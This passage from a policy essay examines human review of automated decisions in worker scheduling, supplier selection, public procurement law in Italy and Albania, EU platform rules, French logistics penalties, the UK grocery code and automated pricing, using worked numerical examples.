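The employer can set its own deadline for answering complaints by the booking calendar instead of by a fixed number of days. A complaint that arrives on Monday would then need an answer before the next Monday's bookings open. If the reviewer needs longer, the worker could keep her previous rank in the meantime. She would then lose one week at most if her complaint is justified, and if it is unfounded, somebody else would have chosen shifts a few hours later than they should have.

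It would be better still to ask about absences before they affect the score. If the warehouse operator's 300 workers each have five shifts a week and miss 5 per cent of those 1,500 shifts, there will be 75 absences a week. A supervisor who spends four minutes on each, asking what happened and recording whether the absence was justified, needs five hours a week. This prior review covers only the entries that can change a ranking, rather than all 300 ranks, and it includes workers who would never have complained.

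Someone has to check the forecast separately, early enough for workers to benefit. If the manager learns on Wednesday that a promotion will bring 4,000 extra parcels on Saturday, she can still offer five more shifts. She should offer them first to people whose low rank is under review, because extra shifts are the only way to restore their lost hours without taking hours from a colleague. If there is no extra work, the employer can pay them for the lost hours.

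A correction made after the season is still worthwhile if the employer uses the same records to decide whom to invite back. If a supervisor had recorded the warehouse worker's hospital stay in the week it happened, the next year's recommendation could have taken it into account. When a complaint succeeds in the last week, the employer should still correct the score, even though there are no more shifts to assign.

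## Selecting and removing suppliers

The warehouse operator that scores its seasonal workers can use similar software to choose its cardboard box supplier. A wrong score can cost a small supplier far more than a worker loses in a season. But the supplier usually has fewer rights, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, including sole traders. The rules that protect companies mostly cover public tenders and online platforms.

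### Ninety exclusions without review

Software for choosing suppliers usually starts from a database of each company's prices, certificates, accounts and past deliveries. An eligibility filter removes companies that fail a fixed condition, such as having valid insurance. The software then scores and ranks the rest by price, by the risk that they will go bankrupt or deliver poor goods, or by both. The companies at the top form a shortlist, from which a buyer awards the contract.

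Suppose the operator's database contains 100 box suppliers, and its buyer has ten hours to choose one.

| Step | Companies at the start | Excluded | Time the buyer spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility filter | 100 | 30 | None |
| Score and shortlist | 70 | 60 | None |
| Award | 10 | 9 | One hour per company |

The buyer phones all ten companies, orders samples and finds that the company ranked first makes boxes that collapse when damp. She gives the contract to the company ranked fourth. Her review is clearly more than a formality, but she uses her knowledge and authority only on the companies that the software shortlisted, and the software's decision on the other 90 is final.

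Her records would not show this, because her override rate does not count the 90 unreviewed exclusions. An auditor would see that she rejected the software's first choice and would probably be impressed.

Some of the exclusions may be wrong for simple reasons. One supplier renewed its insurance but uploaded a photograph of the certificate that the software could not read. Another quoted a price per thousand boxes when the form asked for a price per hundred, so it appears ten times as expensive. A company founded last year gets a poor risk score because it has no payment history. The buyer could notice any of these problems in a few minutes, but the shortlist does not show them.

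She could divide her ten hours differently. She could spend five minutes checking the reason for each of the filter's 30 exclusions, which would take two and a half hours. She could then spend ten minutes on each of the companies in places 11 to 20 and on each of ten more drawn at random from the remaining 50, which would take another three hours and 20 minutes. That would leave 25 minutes for each company on the shortlist. The random draw will miss many individual mistakes, but if the software had wrongly rejected five of those 50 companies, she would have a 69 per cent chance of drawing at least one. Finding one would be a good reason to look at the rest.

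### Article 30 of the Italian procurement code

Article 30 of Italy's public procurement code (Legislative Decree 36/2023) sets a rule on human involvement that protects companies bidding for public contracts. The code's provisions on digital procurement have applied since 1 January 2024 (Piantedosi, 2025).

The anti-corruption authority ANAC, which also supervises public contracts, reproduced the text in its *Newsletter n. 7/2023* (2023). Under Article 30, public buyers should automate their work wherever possible, including with artificial intelligence. Under Article 19, they should also evaluate bids automatically where possible and suited to the type of tender. The code therefore treats automation as the goal, subject to conditions. One is that the decision-making process must include a human contribution "capable of checking, validating or rejecting" the automated decision. Bidders have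 the right to know when an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Buyers must also take measures against discriminatory effects on bidders, make sure that the source code is available, and publish a list of the tools they use.

If a public body had been buying the boxes, Article 30's value to the 90 excluded suppliers would depend on how the word "capable" is read. On a lenient reading, it is enough that somebody could have opened the list of exclusions and changed it. On a strict reading, somebody must examine each exclusion, because each is an automated decision about a company. The strict reading is better because the article requires a contribution, and a buyer who never opened the list has contributed nothing to those 90 decisions. However, an authority short of staff could still credibly defend the lenient reading.

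Other parts of the code prohibit some of the exclusions in the example. For everyday goods such as boxes, a public buyer can set up a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list that stays open to new suppliers. The buyer must admit every company that meets the selection criteria, without limiting their number, and must invite all of them to bid for each contract, so keeping only a top ten would be unlawful. The buyer normally has ten working days to assess an application to join, which gives a person time to read it.

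In an electronic auction, software re-ranks the bids as companies lower their prices. The buyer must fully evaluate the bids before the auction begins and send bidders the ranking formula so that each company can check its own position. Buyers may not auction intellectual services that software cannot rank, such as the design of construction works.

Errors in the eligibility filter are harder to contain. Public buyers check companies through a shared electronic file, which other public databases update automatically. This saves companies from sending the same certificates to every buyer, but one wrong entry about unpaid taxes could shut a company out of every tender it enters. Article 30 requires buyers to take measures to correct inaccurate data. But a buyer who sees only "not eligible" on the screen has little reason to suspect an error.

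### The teachers behind the wording

The phrase about checking, validating or rejecting comes almost word for word from Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), a judgment of Italy's highest administrative court about schoolteachers. The teachers had obtained permanent posts under a 2015 reform, and the education ministry used an algorithm to assign them to provinces. Some were sent further from home even though the provinces they had asked for had vacancies.

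The ministry argued that the algorithm merely translated its instructions into mathematics. A lower court had ruled for the teachers, partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm. The Consiglio di Stato upheld the result but viewed automation much more favorably. It encouraged using software for repetitive assignments, which it handles faster than an official and without negligence or bad faith, and the court saw no reason to ban software from decisions that require judgment.

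The court attached conditions, however. The public body must be able to verify that the results are logical and lawful, and a human must be able to check, validate or reject them. The public body must also be able to explain the algorithm, including the priorities and data it uses. Software companies cannot object on grounds of confidentiality, because anyone who supplies a tool for public decisions accepts the transparency that such decisions require.

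The ministry lost because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had filled the vacancies. The court considered this enough to invalidate the procedure, so the lack of human review did not decide the case. An earlier Consiglio di Stato judgment, no. 2270 of 2019, also concerned teachers, and in that case the claimants had proved individual breaches of the law. Much of Article 30's language comes from these two judgments, but they contain little about how thoroughly a person has to check.

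The court had derived the principle from Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects individuals. Article 30 of the procurement code extends it to every "economic operator", including large companies.

### What courts have done with AI in tenders

The best-known Italian judgment on AI in tenders concerns a bidder's AI, not the buyer's. Consip, the state's central purchasing company, had invited bids to clean health service buildings in Umbria. The winner, Dussmann, had promised to use artificial intelligence, and the evaluation committee gave its technical offer high marks. Romeo Gestioni, which came third and just missed a contract, sued. Genuessi (2025) reports in *L'impiego dell'intelligenza artificiale nel giudizio di anomalia dell'offerta* that Romeo's lawyers used answers from ChatGPT to argue that Dussmann's plans were impossible.

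The regional administrative court in Rome rejected the claim on 3 March 2025. It found that Dussmann intended to use AI only as an additional tool for statistics and data processing, and it saw no evident sign of unreliability. Romeo was also trying to replace the committee's judgment with its own, which Italian courts allow only if the committee's assessment is manifestly unreasonable.

The committee had compared the bids in pairs. Genuessi explains that with this method the recorded preferences themselves count as the reasons for the scores. A losing bidder may therefore learn less about a human evaluation than about an automated one, for which Article 30 requires information about the logic. The method also gives buyers a reason to want software, because the number of comparisons on each criterion rises from 45 for ten bids to 4,950 for 100.

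Another part of the same tender is a better model for review. The two leading bids looked suspiciously low, so the officials asked both companies to explain their costs. They found the answers unsatisfactory, asked again, and only then accepted the bids. A buyer could likewise question a supplier about a poor risk score before making a decision, and the young company without a payment history could reply with a bank guarantee.

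In judgment no. 4857 of 4 June 2025, the Consiglio di Stato distinguished an algorithmic decision from an algorithm that merely supports a decision reserved strictly to humans (quoted in Benelli, 2025, *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza amministrativa*). The distinction is sensible, but it gives authorities an incentive to describe everything as support. If an algorithm ranks 100 suppliers and the buyer chooses among the top ten, the ranking supports the buyer's choice but also eliminates the other 90. To recognize this, a court would have to apply the distinction to each supplier separately.

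Italy's AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, takes a similar approach for all public bodies. They may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. This prevents officials from blaming the software but doesn't ensure that they review the cases. An official responsible for 90 exclusions she never saw would take the blame for the system's mistakes, as Green warned.

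*Delibera n. 148 del 1° aprile 2026* (2026) revises ANAC's model notice for large supply and service contracts in response to the new law. It also cites the EU's AI Act and an opinion that the Consiglio di Stato gave in January. The two rulings from 2025 don't settle what happens to an award when the buyer's software has excluded a bidder and nobody has checked the decision. For now, many cases should be easy to check. Genuessi cites the Consiglio di Stato's report on the draft code, which says that tenders mostly use simple "if, then" rules to compare known features of the bids. A person can check such a rule quickly if she sees which condition the company failed. With machine learning, she may not be able to work out why a company ranked 40th, even from the source code.

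### Albania's virtual minister

Albania began with an announcement instead of a legal text. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption. It had begun that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on a government website. The government did not disclose who would oversee Diella or how it would prevent manipulation.

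Diella had much less legal power than its title implied. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella, so a human politician remained accountable. The public body making a purchase awards the contract, and calling a program a minister does not by itself transfer that power. Neither the announcement nor Rama's later remarks specify which official signs an award that Diella has prepared, or whether that official may refuse.

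More than a year later, the government still described AI in procurement as something about to begin. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency, presents it as an aim of the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj. In October 2026, Ibrahimaj said it would start that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026).

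24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a video message from Diella introduced a new model of centralised purchasing in November. Rama used the occasion to announce a second system, Gjoni, which will focus on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", because anyone with concerns could follow it and check it manually. This is a considerable retreat from letting software award tenders by itself. A losing company could inspect the file, but Rama did not mention an official with the authority to change the result.

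In a country where officials sell contracts, there is a serious argument for not letting them override the software, because dishonest companies will want to buy that power. The Consiglio di Stato made a milder version of this point when it praised automation for excluding bad faith. But people still write the tender conditions, supply the data and build the software, so a briber can approach them instead. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* reports that the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, found that the agency which created Diella was under investigation over manipulated tenders. The investigation proves nothing about Diella, but it shows why removing the last official in the chain would not be enough. Requiring officials to publish a reason for every override would make the power harder to sell while keeping it available for cases like the misread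 insurance certificate.

### Sellers on online platforms

Private companies do not have to follow procurement codes, but online marketplaces have some comparable duties towards their sellers. A marketplace controls sellers' access to customers, though it is not a customer itself, and its software can remove a product or suspend an account within seconds. If a platform does this because it considers the content illegal or in breach of its terms, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, requires it to give reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The seller, which may be a company, then has at least six months to complain free of charge.

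Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This requirement applies only once a seller complains, so software may still suspend the seller by itself. The act requires a timely answer but sets no fixed deadline, and the platform need not lift the suspension in the meantime. A toy seller suspended in early December could therefore miss the Christmas season even if it later wins its complaint.

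"Supervision" is also a weak word. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the decision to suspend a courier, but under this wording a marketplace could argue that one qualified employee is supervising software that drafts thousands of replies a day. The words "not solely" weaken this argument because they refer to the decision on each complaint. The article would be better if it also said what the employee has to look at.

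Article 20 does not protect all sellers. Small platforms are exempt, and a drop in search ranking is not necessarily a sanction. If the drop results from one of Amazon's price ceilings, the seller's protection would depend on whether the platform treats the price as a breach of its terms. The article also does not cover manufacturers that sell their goods to the platform itself, because they are ordinary suppliers.

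The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, gives business users further rights. A platform must explain its reasons for restricting or suspending them, and normally has to give 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending the service altogether. It must disclose the main parameters that determine ranking, and larger platforms must run an internal complaints system. They must give each complainant an individual outcome in plain language, but the regulation does not expressly require a person to decide the complaint.

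The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also repeal this regulation, on the grounds that newer laws such as the Digital Services Act have largely overtaken it. Some provisions that other EU laws refer to would stay in force for a transitional period. Sellers would lose little protection on human review, because the Digital Services Act has the stronger rule. The 30 days' notice is valuable because it gives a seller time to object while it still has an income, and the Digital Services Act has no equivalent.

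### Freedom of contract and dependence

The private warehouse operator has none of these duties when it buys boxes from another company. Buyers defend this by appealing to freedom of contract, under which a private company spends its own money and may normally refuse a supplier without giving a reason. Before the operator had the software, its buyer might have phoned three box makers she knew and ignored the other 97, and nobody would have demanded a review of those exclusions. The software at least compared all 100. If every exclusion required an examination, a buyer with a small order would go back to phoning three acquaintances, and the young company without a payment history would be no better off. Buyers also worry that suppliers who know the formula will find ways to raise their scores without making better boxes.

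This argument is strong for a company that has never supplied the operator but much weaker for one that already depends on it. Suppose a box maker sells 60 per cent of its output to the operator and has bought a machine to make the unusual sizes the operator needs. The software removes suppliers when fewer than 90 per cent of their deliveries pass inspection. Of the box maker's last 50 deliveries, 44 (88 per cent) passed. In two of the six failures, one of the operator's forklifts had crushed the boxes. Without those two failures, the figure would be 92 per cent and the box maker would keep its main customer.

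The supplier could have explained this in one phone call, but it may have no right to make its case. It may also hesitate to complain about smaller injustices, such as deductions from its payments, because it needs the next order. Competition law and national rules on economic dependence help in some cases. French law, for example, can make a company liable for ending an established business relationship without sufficient written notice. Such rules give the supplier time or money but don't require anyone to check the score.

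A supplier can also be dependent without having a dominant customer. If many buyers get their risk scores from the same agency, a mistake such as confusing two companies with similar names can shut a supplier out of most of the market at once, even though each buyer is exercising its freedom of contract. The arrangement resembles the one in SCHUFA, but a company cannot rely on that ruling.

A private buyer can accommodate both arguments with little extra work by treating removal differently from selection. Rejected applicants could get an automatic message stating which condition they failed, so the supplier with the unreadable certificate could send it again. For an existing supplier, the buyer could ask for an explanation before the software ends the relationship. If the buyer has 20 regular suppliers and the software proposes removing two of them in a year, even half a day on each would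 add up to only one working day.

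## Charging penalties to suppliers and contractors

A buyer that keeps a supplier can still charge it for poor service. Many supply contracts set a penalty for goods that arrive late, incomplete or damaged, and software can handle everything from recording the delivery to deducting the penalty.

Suppose a supermarket chain orders 1,000 cases of yoghurt at €10 each, and its contract requires the dairy to deliver at least 98 per cent of every order. An employee at the depot scans the pallets, and the software counts 960 cases, 20 fewer than the contract requires. The contract sets the penalty at €10 for each case below the target, so the software issues a €200 penalty and subtracts it from the chain's next payment. Nobody at the chain has to check the penalty, and the dairy may first hear of it when the payment is €200 short.

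A reviewer who compared the scans with other records could find several kinds of mistake.

| What happened | What the software records | Where a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner skipped a pallet of 40 cases | An incomplete delivery | The signed delivery note or the next stock count |
| The lorry arrived on time but waited 90 minutes for a free dock | A late delivery | The log at the depot gate |
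| The buyer raised the order from 600 to 1,000 cases the evening before | An incomplete delivery | The order history |
| Police closed the motorway after an accident | A late delivery | The driver's messages and traffic reports |

If the scanner skipped a pallet, the dairy delivered everything and owes nothing. The chain itself caused the wait at the dock and the late change to the order. The closed motorway is harder to judge, because the delivery was late and the reviewer has to decide whether the dairy should have allowed for it. An accident is a good excuse, but a dairy whose lorries get stuck in the same traffic every Friday should send them earlier.

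### A €200 penalty that costs €180 to contest

To contest the €200 penalty, a clerk at the dairy has to find the delivery note, ask the driver what happened, fill in the chain's form and chase the reply. If this takes three hours at €60 an hour, it costs €180. A successful complaint leaves the dairy only €20 better off, and an unsuccessful one costs it €180 on top of the penalty. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the dairy would recover €160 on average and spend €180. On money alone, it should complain only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning.

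Contesting several penalties together costs less than contesting each one separately. If the same faulty scanner caused 30 of them, the dairy could spend ten hours (€600) to recover €6,000. But it would first have to notice the pattern, which is hard because the scans are in the chain's system.

A low number of disputes does not show that penalties are correct. Suppose the chain issues 1,000 penalties of €200 in a year and 300 are wrong. Suppliers contest only the 20 for which they have excellent evidence, and the chain refunds all 20. A manager who looked only at the disputes would conclude that 98 per cent of the penalties were correct, when the true figure is 70 per cent. The chain would also keep €56,000 that it was not owed, even though nobody acted dishonestly. To estimate the real error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the uncontested penalties.

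Suppliers may also stay silent to protect their relationship with the buyer. A French Senate inquiry into the margins of manufacturers and retailers held 189 hearings between December 2025 and May 2026 (Sénat, *Guerre des prix*, 2026). It found that the balance of power between most manufacturers and large retailers had tilted towards the retailers (Holland, *French Senate inquiry hits out at large retailers*, 2026). It is unknown how many wrong penalties suppliers accept because they fear losing their next order.

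The chain could make complaints much cheaper by sending its scans and gate log with each penalty. If the clerk then needed 20 minutes instead of three hours, a complaint would cost €20 and would be worth making if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of success.

### France's rules on logistics penalties

French law calls these charges logistics penalties and regulates them in unusual detail. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2024-1087 QPC du 30 avril 2024* (2024), an official commentary on a ruling by France's constitutional court, describes how the rules developed. From 2005, retailers could not automatically deduct penalties from what they owed suppliers, but this specific ban disappeared in 2019 when the government rewrote part of the Commercial Code. That year, a National Assembly inquiry reported unanimous agreement that the number and size of penalties had become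 disproportionate. Contracts set such high delivery rates that penalties became almost automatic, retailers often gave little justification, and suppliers found it tedious to claim refunds.

Parliament restored the ban in December 2020 and added Article L. 441-17 to the Commercial Code in October 2021, as part of a law to protect farmers' income. It tightened the article in March 2023. The table applies the current rules to the yoghurt delivery, using the translation in French Business Law's *Article L441-17 of the French Commercial code*.

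| Rule | Effect on the €200 penalty |
|---|---|
| The contract must allow a sufficient margin of error for the planned volume of deliveries | A tolerance of 2 per cent may or may not be enough |
| The retailer must send proof of the breach and of its loss together with the penalty notice | The chain has to send evidence of the missing cases and show what their absence cost it |
| The supplier must have a reasonable time to verify and contest the complaint | The dairy can look for its delivery note before paying |
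| The penalty must be proportionate to the loss and at most 2 per cent of the value of the products ordered in the category concerned | The cap on €10,000 of yoghurt is €200, so the chain may charge this much only if its loss justifies it |
| Only stock-outs justify a penalty, unless the retailer documents another loss in writing | The dairy owes nothing if the chain had enough yoghurt left and cannot document another loss |
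| The retailer must take account of circumstances beyond the parties' control, and may not charge anything in cases of force majeure | The closed motorway counts in the dairy's favour |
| The retailer may not deduct the penalty automatically from the supplier's invoice | The chain has to pay the invoice and collect the €200 separately |

A retailer also cannot charge for a breach that is more than a year old, or demand payment of a penalty sooner than it pays for goods. If the chain pays its suppliers after 30 days, the dairy has at least 30 days to pay the penalty. The article applies to distributors but not wholesalers, so it would probably not help the box maker, whose customer uses the boxes instead of reselling them.

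### Proof instead of a reviewer

Article L. 441-17 does not mention human review, and it applies in the same way whether a person or software issued the penalty. But to comply with it, the chain must find out much of what a good review would uncover. It has to check whether the yoghurt ran out in order to prove a loss, and why the lorry was late in order to take account of a closed motorway.

Software could attach the scans and stock levels to each notice, give the dairy three weeks to respond and leave the invoice unchanged. For a simple shortage, a fully automated process might therefore comply. Outside events are harder to deal with because the depot records when the lorry arrived but not what delayed it.

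One advantage of the French approach over having a chain employee approve each penalty is that the evidence goes to the company with the strongest interest in finding a mistake. The chain's reviewer might see hundreds of cases a week and works for the company that collects the money, while the dairy's clerk sees only a few and can phone the driver.

The approach is weaker once the dairy has found the mistake. If the scanner skipped a pallet, its log will wrongly show that 40 cases were missing, much as an Amazon warehouse's scan log would confirm a low score. The dairy can reply with a signed delivery note, but the article does not specify who at the chain has to read it, whether that person can cancel the penalty, or how soon they must answer. An employee could reject every objection in a few seconds. The dairy would still have good arguments in court, but it is unlikely to sue over €200.

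The ban on automatic deductions helps the dairy because it changes who keeps the money when a dispute isn't worth pursuing. If the chain has already deducted the €200, the dairy has to spend €180 trying to get it back, and will often give up. If the chain has to collect the penalty separately, the dairy can decline to pay, and the chain has to decide whether to pursue such a small sum. The ban has also become stricter. The 2020 version banned deductions only where the debt was not yet certain and due and the supplier had been unable to check the complaint, and the current version drops that condition.

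Under the text in French Business Law's *Article L441-18*, a supplier can also charge a retailer that breaks its own commitments, with a similar cap of 2 per cent. If the chain had promised prompt unloading in the contract, the dairy could charge it for the 90 minutes the lorry spent waiting. But a supplier that is afraid to contest a retailer's penalty is unlikely to impose one of its own.

### Orders to two retailers

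The DGCCRF, the French authority for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, enforces these rules. By February 2022, it had finished investigating the regional buying centre of a retailer that the government did not name. According to the Ministère de l'Économie's *Négociations commerciales dans le secteur de la grande distribution alimentaire* (2022), inspectors found that the centre had sent suppliers no evidence to justify its penalties and had deducted the sums even when suppliers contested them.

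According to the press release, the DGCCRF would begin a procedure to order the centre to stop within three months or pay a daily fine. Two other retailers were under closer investigation over their penalties. The release also mentions a fine of more than €19 million for a different retailer, whose contracts with many of its suppliers in France did not properly show what those suppliers had paid to an international buying centre.

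The buying centre's two practices reinforced each other, because a supplier that received no evidence could not easily tell whether a penalty was justified, and by the time it found out, the money had already been deducted. Deducting penalties after a supplier had objected was worse, because the retailer then knew of a specific case that somebody ought to examine.

On 27 September 2022 the authorities ordered the buying group of E. Leclerc, one of France's largest supermarket chains, to change some of its contract terms, including by adding a sufficient margin of error for certain products. The group asked the administrative court in Melun to annul the order. It also challenged the law itself, arguing that Parliament had not defined a "sufficient" margin even though a retailer that failed to provide one could face a civil fine. That fine can reach €5 million, three times the undue benefit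 or 5 per cent of the company's turnover in France, whichever is highest.

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision on 30 April 2024. It found the notion of a sufficient margin of error neither imprecise nor ambiguous, because the parties can assess it case by case against the planned volume of deliveries. It examined only this sentence of the article. It was not the constitutional court's role to decide whether Leclerc's contracts gave suppliers enough room for error.

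Leclerc had a practical point, since somebody has to enter a number in the software. Parliament had considered an amendment that would have prevented contracts from demanding delivery of more than 95 per cent of an order, but the Senate's rapporteur, Anne-Catherine Loisier, argued that the right figure depends on the volume. She thought 99 per cent would be excessive for 100,000 bottles, while 98 per cent would not be disproportionate for 2,000 products.

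Her examples are a little puzzling, because a target of 99 per cent still allows 1,000 missing bottles out of 100,000, and small random mistakes tend to average out in large deliveries. She may have been thinking of how hard it is to produce so much on time. Either way, the exchange supports letting people who know the product set the target, as long as they record their reasons. The courts also give retailers some guidance, since the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, had earlier approved a ruling against a contract that demanded 98.5 per cent.

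A margin of error prevents many trivial penalties, but it does not separate justified penalties from mistaken ones. The skipped pallet was 4 per cent of the yoghurt order, so the software would have charged the dairy even with a tolerance of 3 per cent.

### The dispute over the guidelines

In July 2022, the DGCCRF published guidelines on how it interprets the article, and it updated them in November 2023. Manufacturers and some members of parliament have criticised the update and a later draft.

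For the cap, the 2023 guidelines allow a product category to include other products from the same "homogeneous family". Frédéric Descrozaille and Aurélie Trouvé object in *Rapport d'information sur l'application de la loi n° 2023-221* (2024) that Parliament meant only the product line with the shortage. Descrozaille introduced the law that created the cap, though he and Trouvé concede that its wording is ambiguous. If the dairy's order also contained €30,000 of butter, the cap on the penalty for missing yoghurt would be €200 under their reading, or €800 if yoghurt and butter counted as one family.

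The cap limits how much a mistake can cost, but a supplier needs proof of the retailer's loss to discover the mistake. Manufacturers told the two deputies that retailers were not providing this proof and that everyone was concentrating on the cap. The explanatory statement of an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale also claimed that retailers were still sending penalty invoices without any proof of loss. Both claims come from people who wanted stricter rules or enforcement, and neither includes a count. In response, Descrozaille and Trouvé sensibly asked the DGCCRF to check for proof of loss during its inspections.

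By November 2025 the DGCCRF was consulting on another revision. The deputy Ronceret, in *Révision des lignes directrices de la DGCCRF sur les pénalités logistiques*, a written question to the government, reported that many businesses saw the draft as a reversal. According to her, it would:

- treat penalties as a nearly automatic right of the retailer, even under contracts that had expired;
- change the point from which the one-year limit runs;
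- call into question the duty to show a loss in each case.

This is the critics' description of a draft. If it is accurate, the third change would matter most for review. A chain that no longer had to show a loss each time could go back to charging for every shortage, and its software would need only the order and the scan. The history of the law strongly supports the critics. In a 2022 report on what Parliament had intended, the Sénat concluded that a penalty requires a loss that somebody has assessed and established. Guidelines also cannot remove the article's requirement of proof, so a supplier could still rely on it in court. But most suppliers never go to court, and the DGCCRF's reading of the article determines what its inspectors look for.

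Ronceret also wrote that abusive penalties had clearly declined since the reforms. The authorities have figures that could help test this. According to French Business Law's *Article L441-19 of the French Commercial code*, each retailer must report every year how much it imposed and collected in penalties each month. Suppliers must report the corresponding figures, so the DGCCRF can compare the two. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €500,000, or up to €1 million for a repeated breach.

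The difference between the penalties a retailer imposes and the amount it collects resembles an override rate. If a retailer imposed €10 million and collected €6 million, it abandoned or failed to recover 40 per cent of what it had charged. It might have corrected many mistakes, but it might also have imposed inflated penalties and traded them away in price negotiations. Outsiders cannot tell which from the figures, and they cannot investigate because the government sends its summary only to two parliamentary committee chairs and is not allowed to publish it.

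### The retailers' case

Retailers have good reason to want penalties, because modern supply chains hold little spare stock and a missed delivery can leave shelves empty within days. Contracts therefore set minimum delivery rates, and a penalty gives the supplier a reason to meet them. Even the Senate rapporteur who complained that penalties had increasingly become a "profit centre" did not question that they should exist.

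A retailer can also object that losses are hard to prove. If the yoghurt runs out on a Saturday, some customers will buy another brand and others will do their weekly shopping elsewhere, but no system records why they left. If documenting each loss cost the chain €100, the chain would drop many small penalties that suppliers deserved, and an unreliable dairy could go on delivering slightly too little every week. A fixed formula that both companies signed is cheaper and treats all suppliers alike.

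Suppliers range from small dairies to multinational food companies, which can employ people to contest penalties full time. Retailers justified buying jointly with foreign partners by telling Descrozaille and Trouvé that some international suppliers are more powerful than they are.

These are good arguments for using a formula to calculate the sum. They are less convincing as arguments for not checking whether the shortage happened, and they do not justify taking the money before the supplier has had a chance to reply. The chain could calculate penalties automatically, send the supplier the records and have a person answer any objections.

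But the chain has little financial reason to do more than that. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 penalties in the earlier example would need about 333 hours, which would cost €20,000. If she caught all 300 mistakes, the chain would also lose the €56,000 it would otherwise have kept. The review would save suppliers far more than it cost but leave the chain €76,000 worse off. An employer that wrongly dismisses a good worker at least loses the worker, whereas a retailer makes money from a wrong penalty. Retailers may still want to review penalties to keep reliable suppliers, but depending on their goodwill is risky.

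### Amazon's deductions in Britain

In the United Kingdom, the Groceries Supply Code of Practice covers deductions that large grocery retailers make from suppliers' payments. An official, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, enforces it against 14 companies, including Tesco, Aldi and Amazon.

On 20 June 2025 the Groceries Code Adjudicator opened an investigation into Amazon. The *Notice of Investigation* (2025) states that the Adjudicator had reasonable grounds to suspect that Amazon had breached the code's rule against delays in payment since 1 March 2022. Amazon had already made some changes after earlier discussions, but the Adjudicator remained concerned. The investigation covers how Amazon records the receipt of goods, how it manages and escalates suppliers' concerns about deductions, and how it uses settlements of deductions in commercial negotiations.

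The notice does not allege that software made these deductions, or that nobody reviewed them. But if the first employee a supplier reaches can only repeat what the receiving system recorded, escalation should take the complaint to somebody with the authority to cancel the deduction. The time this takes also matters because of the rule on late payment. A retailer that wrongly withholds £5,000 and repays it after eight months has corrected the mistake, but it has still paid the supplier eight months late.

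Settlements can hide mistakes even from a retailer that wants to correct them. Suppose a supplier disputes £50,000 of deductions and accepts £30,000 as part of a deal on next year's prices. Both companies may be glad to end the argument, but neither has established which deductions were wrong, so a faulty scanner will keep producing wrong ones.

The outcome was still undecided in mid-2026, so the investigation is not proof of a breach. According to its newsletter *Edition 44*, the Groceries Code Adjudicator had interviewed suppliers and received information from Amazon, and was analysing the evidence.

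The British system also protects suppliers who are afraid to complain. They can report problems to the Adjudicator anonymously, or contact a compliance officer at the retailer, who must keep their identity confidential. All 14 retailers have promised that suppliers who raise an issue will not suffer for it. Hiding a supplier's identity helps with complaints about a general practice, such as slow refunds, but is less useful for a single €200 penalty, because the retailer cannot check a delivery without knowing whose it was.

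### When the contractor is an individual

Suppose the dairy hires a self-employed driver to take the yoghurt to the depot, and its software deducts €200 from her €800 pay for the week because she arrived late. Unlike a limited company, she may be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if the deduction was solely automated. Losing a quarter of her weekly income would probably count as a significant effect. She could also argue that the deduction has a legal effect whatever its size, because it reduces what the dairy owes her under their contract.

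If the dairy relies on the exception for contracts, the driver can demand human intervention. French law does not guarantee the dairy the same right when the supermarket chain charges it. But Article 22 does not cap the deduction or require the dairy to send proof of its loss. It also allows an automatic deduction that falls under one of its exceptions, so the driver may have to ask for her €200 back and manage without it until somebody has considered her complaint. The French rules would let the dairy keep its money during its dispute with the chain, even if the same closed motorway led to both charges.

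## Setting prices

One reviewer would need about 333 hours a year to check all 1,000 of the supermarket chain's penalties, but checking all of its prices would be impractical. If the chain sells 20,000 products in 50 stores and its software updates them weekly, it sets a million prices a week. At ten seconds each, checking them would take almost 2,800 hours, or the working week of about 70 people. Ten seconds is barely enough to read the product's name and compare the old price with the new one.

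Too many recommendations can also be a problem for businesses with far fewer prices. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied hotels where software recommends prices to managers. According to their paper, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* (University of Salzburg), the managers found it difficult to adjust room prices because there were so many recommendations.

Unlike a wrong dismissal, a wrong price usually does little harm to any one customer, and the company can correct it the next day. Companies therefore tend to let software set most prices within limits, have people look at the exceptions, and check a sample of the rest.

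### Limits, exceptions and samples

A limit on automated pricing can be a minimum price, a maximum price or the largest change allowed in a week. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions two accidents that such limits would have prevented. Software that tracked competitors' prices raised the price of a textbook to $23 million, which a maximum price would have stopped. A fault in another tool priced thousands of products at £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000, which a minimum price would have stopped.

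A manager who sets limits on the software's prices makes more of the decision herself when the limits are closer together. If she lets the software price a yoghurt between €1.20 and €1.30, she has made most of the decision, but a range of €0.50 to €5 leaves it to the software.

Suppose 500 of the chain's million prices break a limit each week. An analyst who spends two minutes on each needs about 17 hours. She will catch a yoghurt whose price jumped from €1.20 to €12, but not one that expires tomorrow and is still at full price, because an unchanged price does not trigger an alert.

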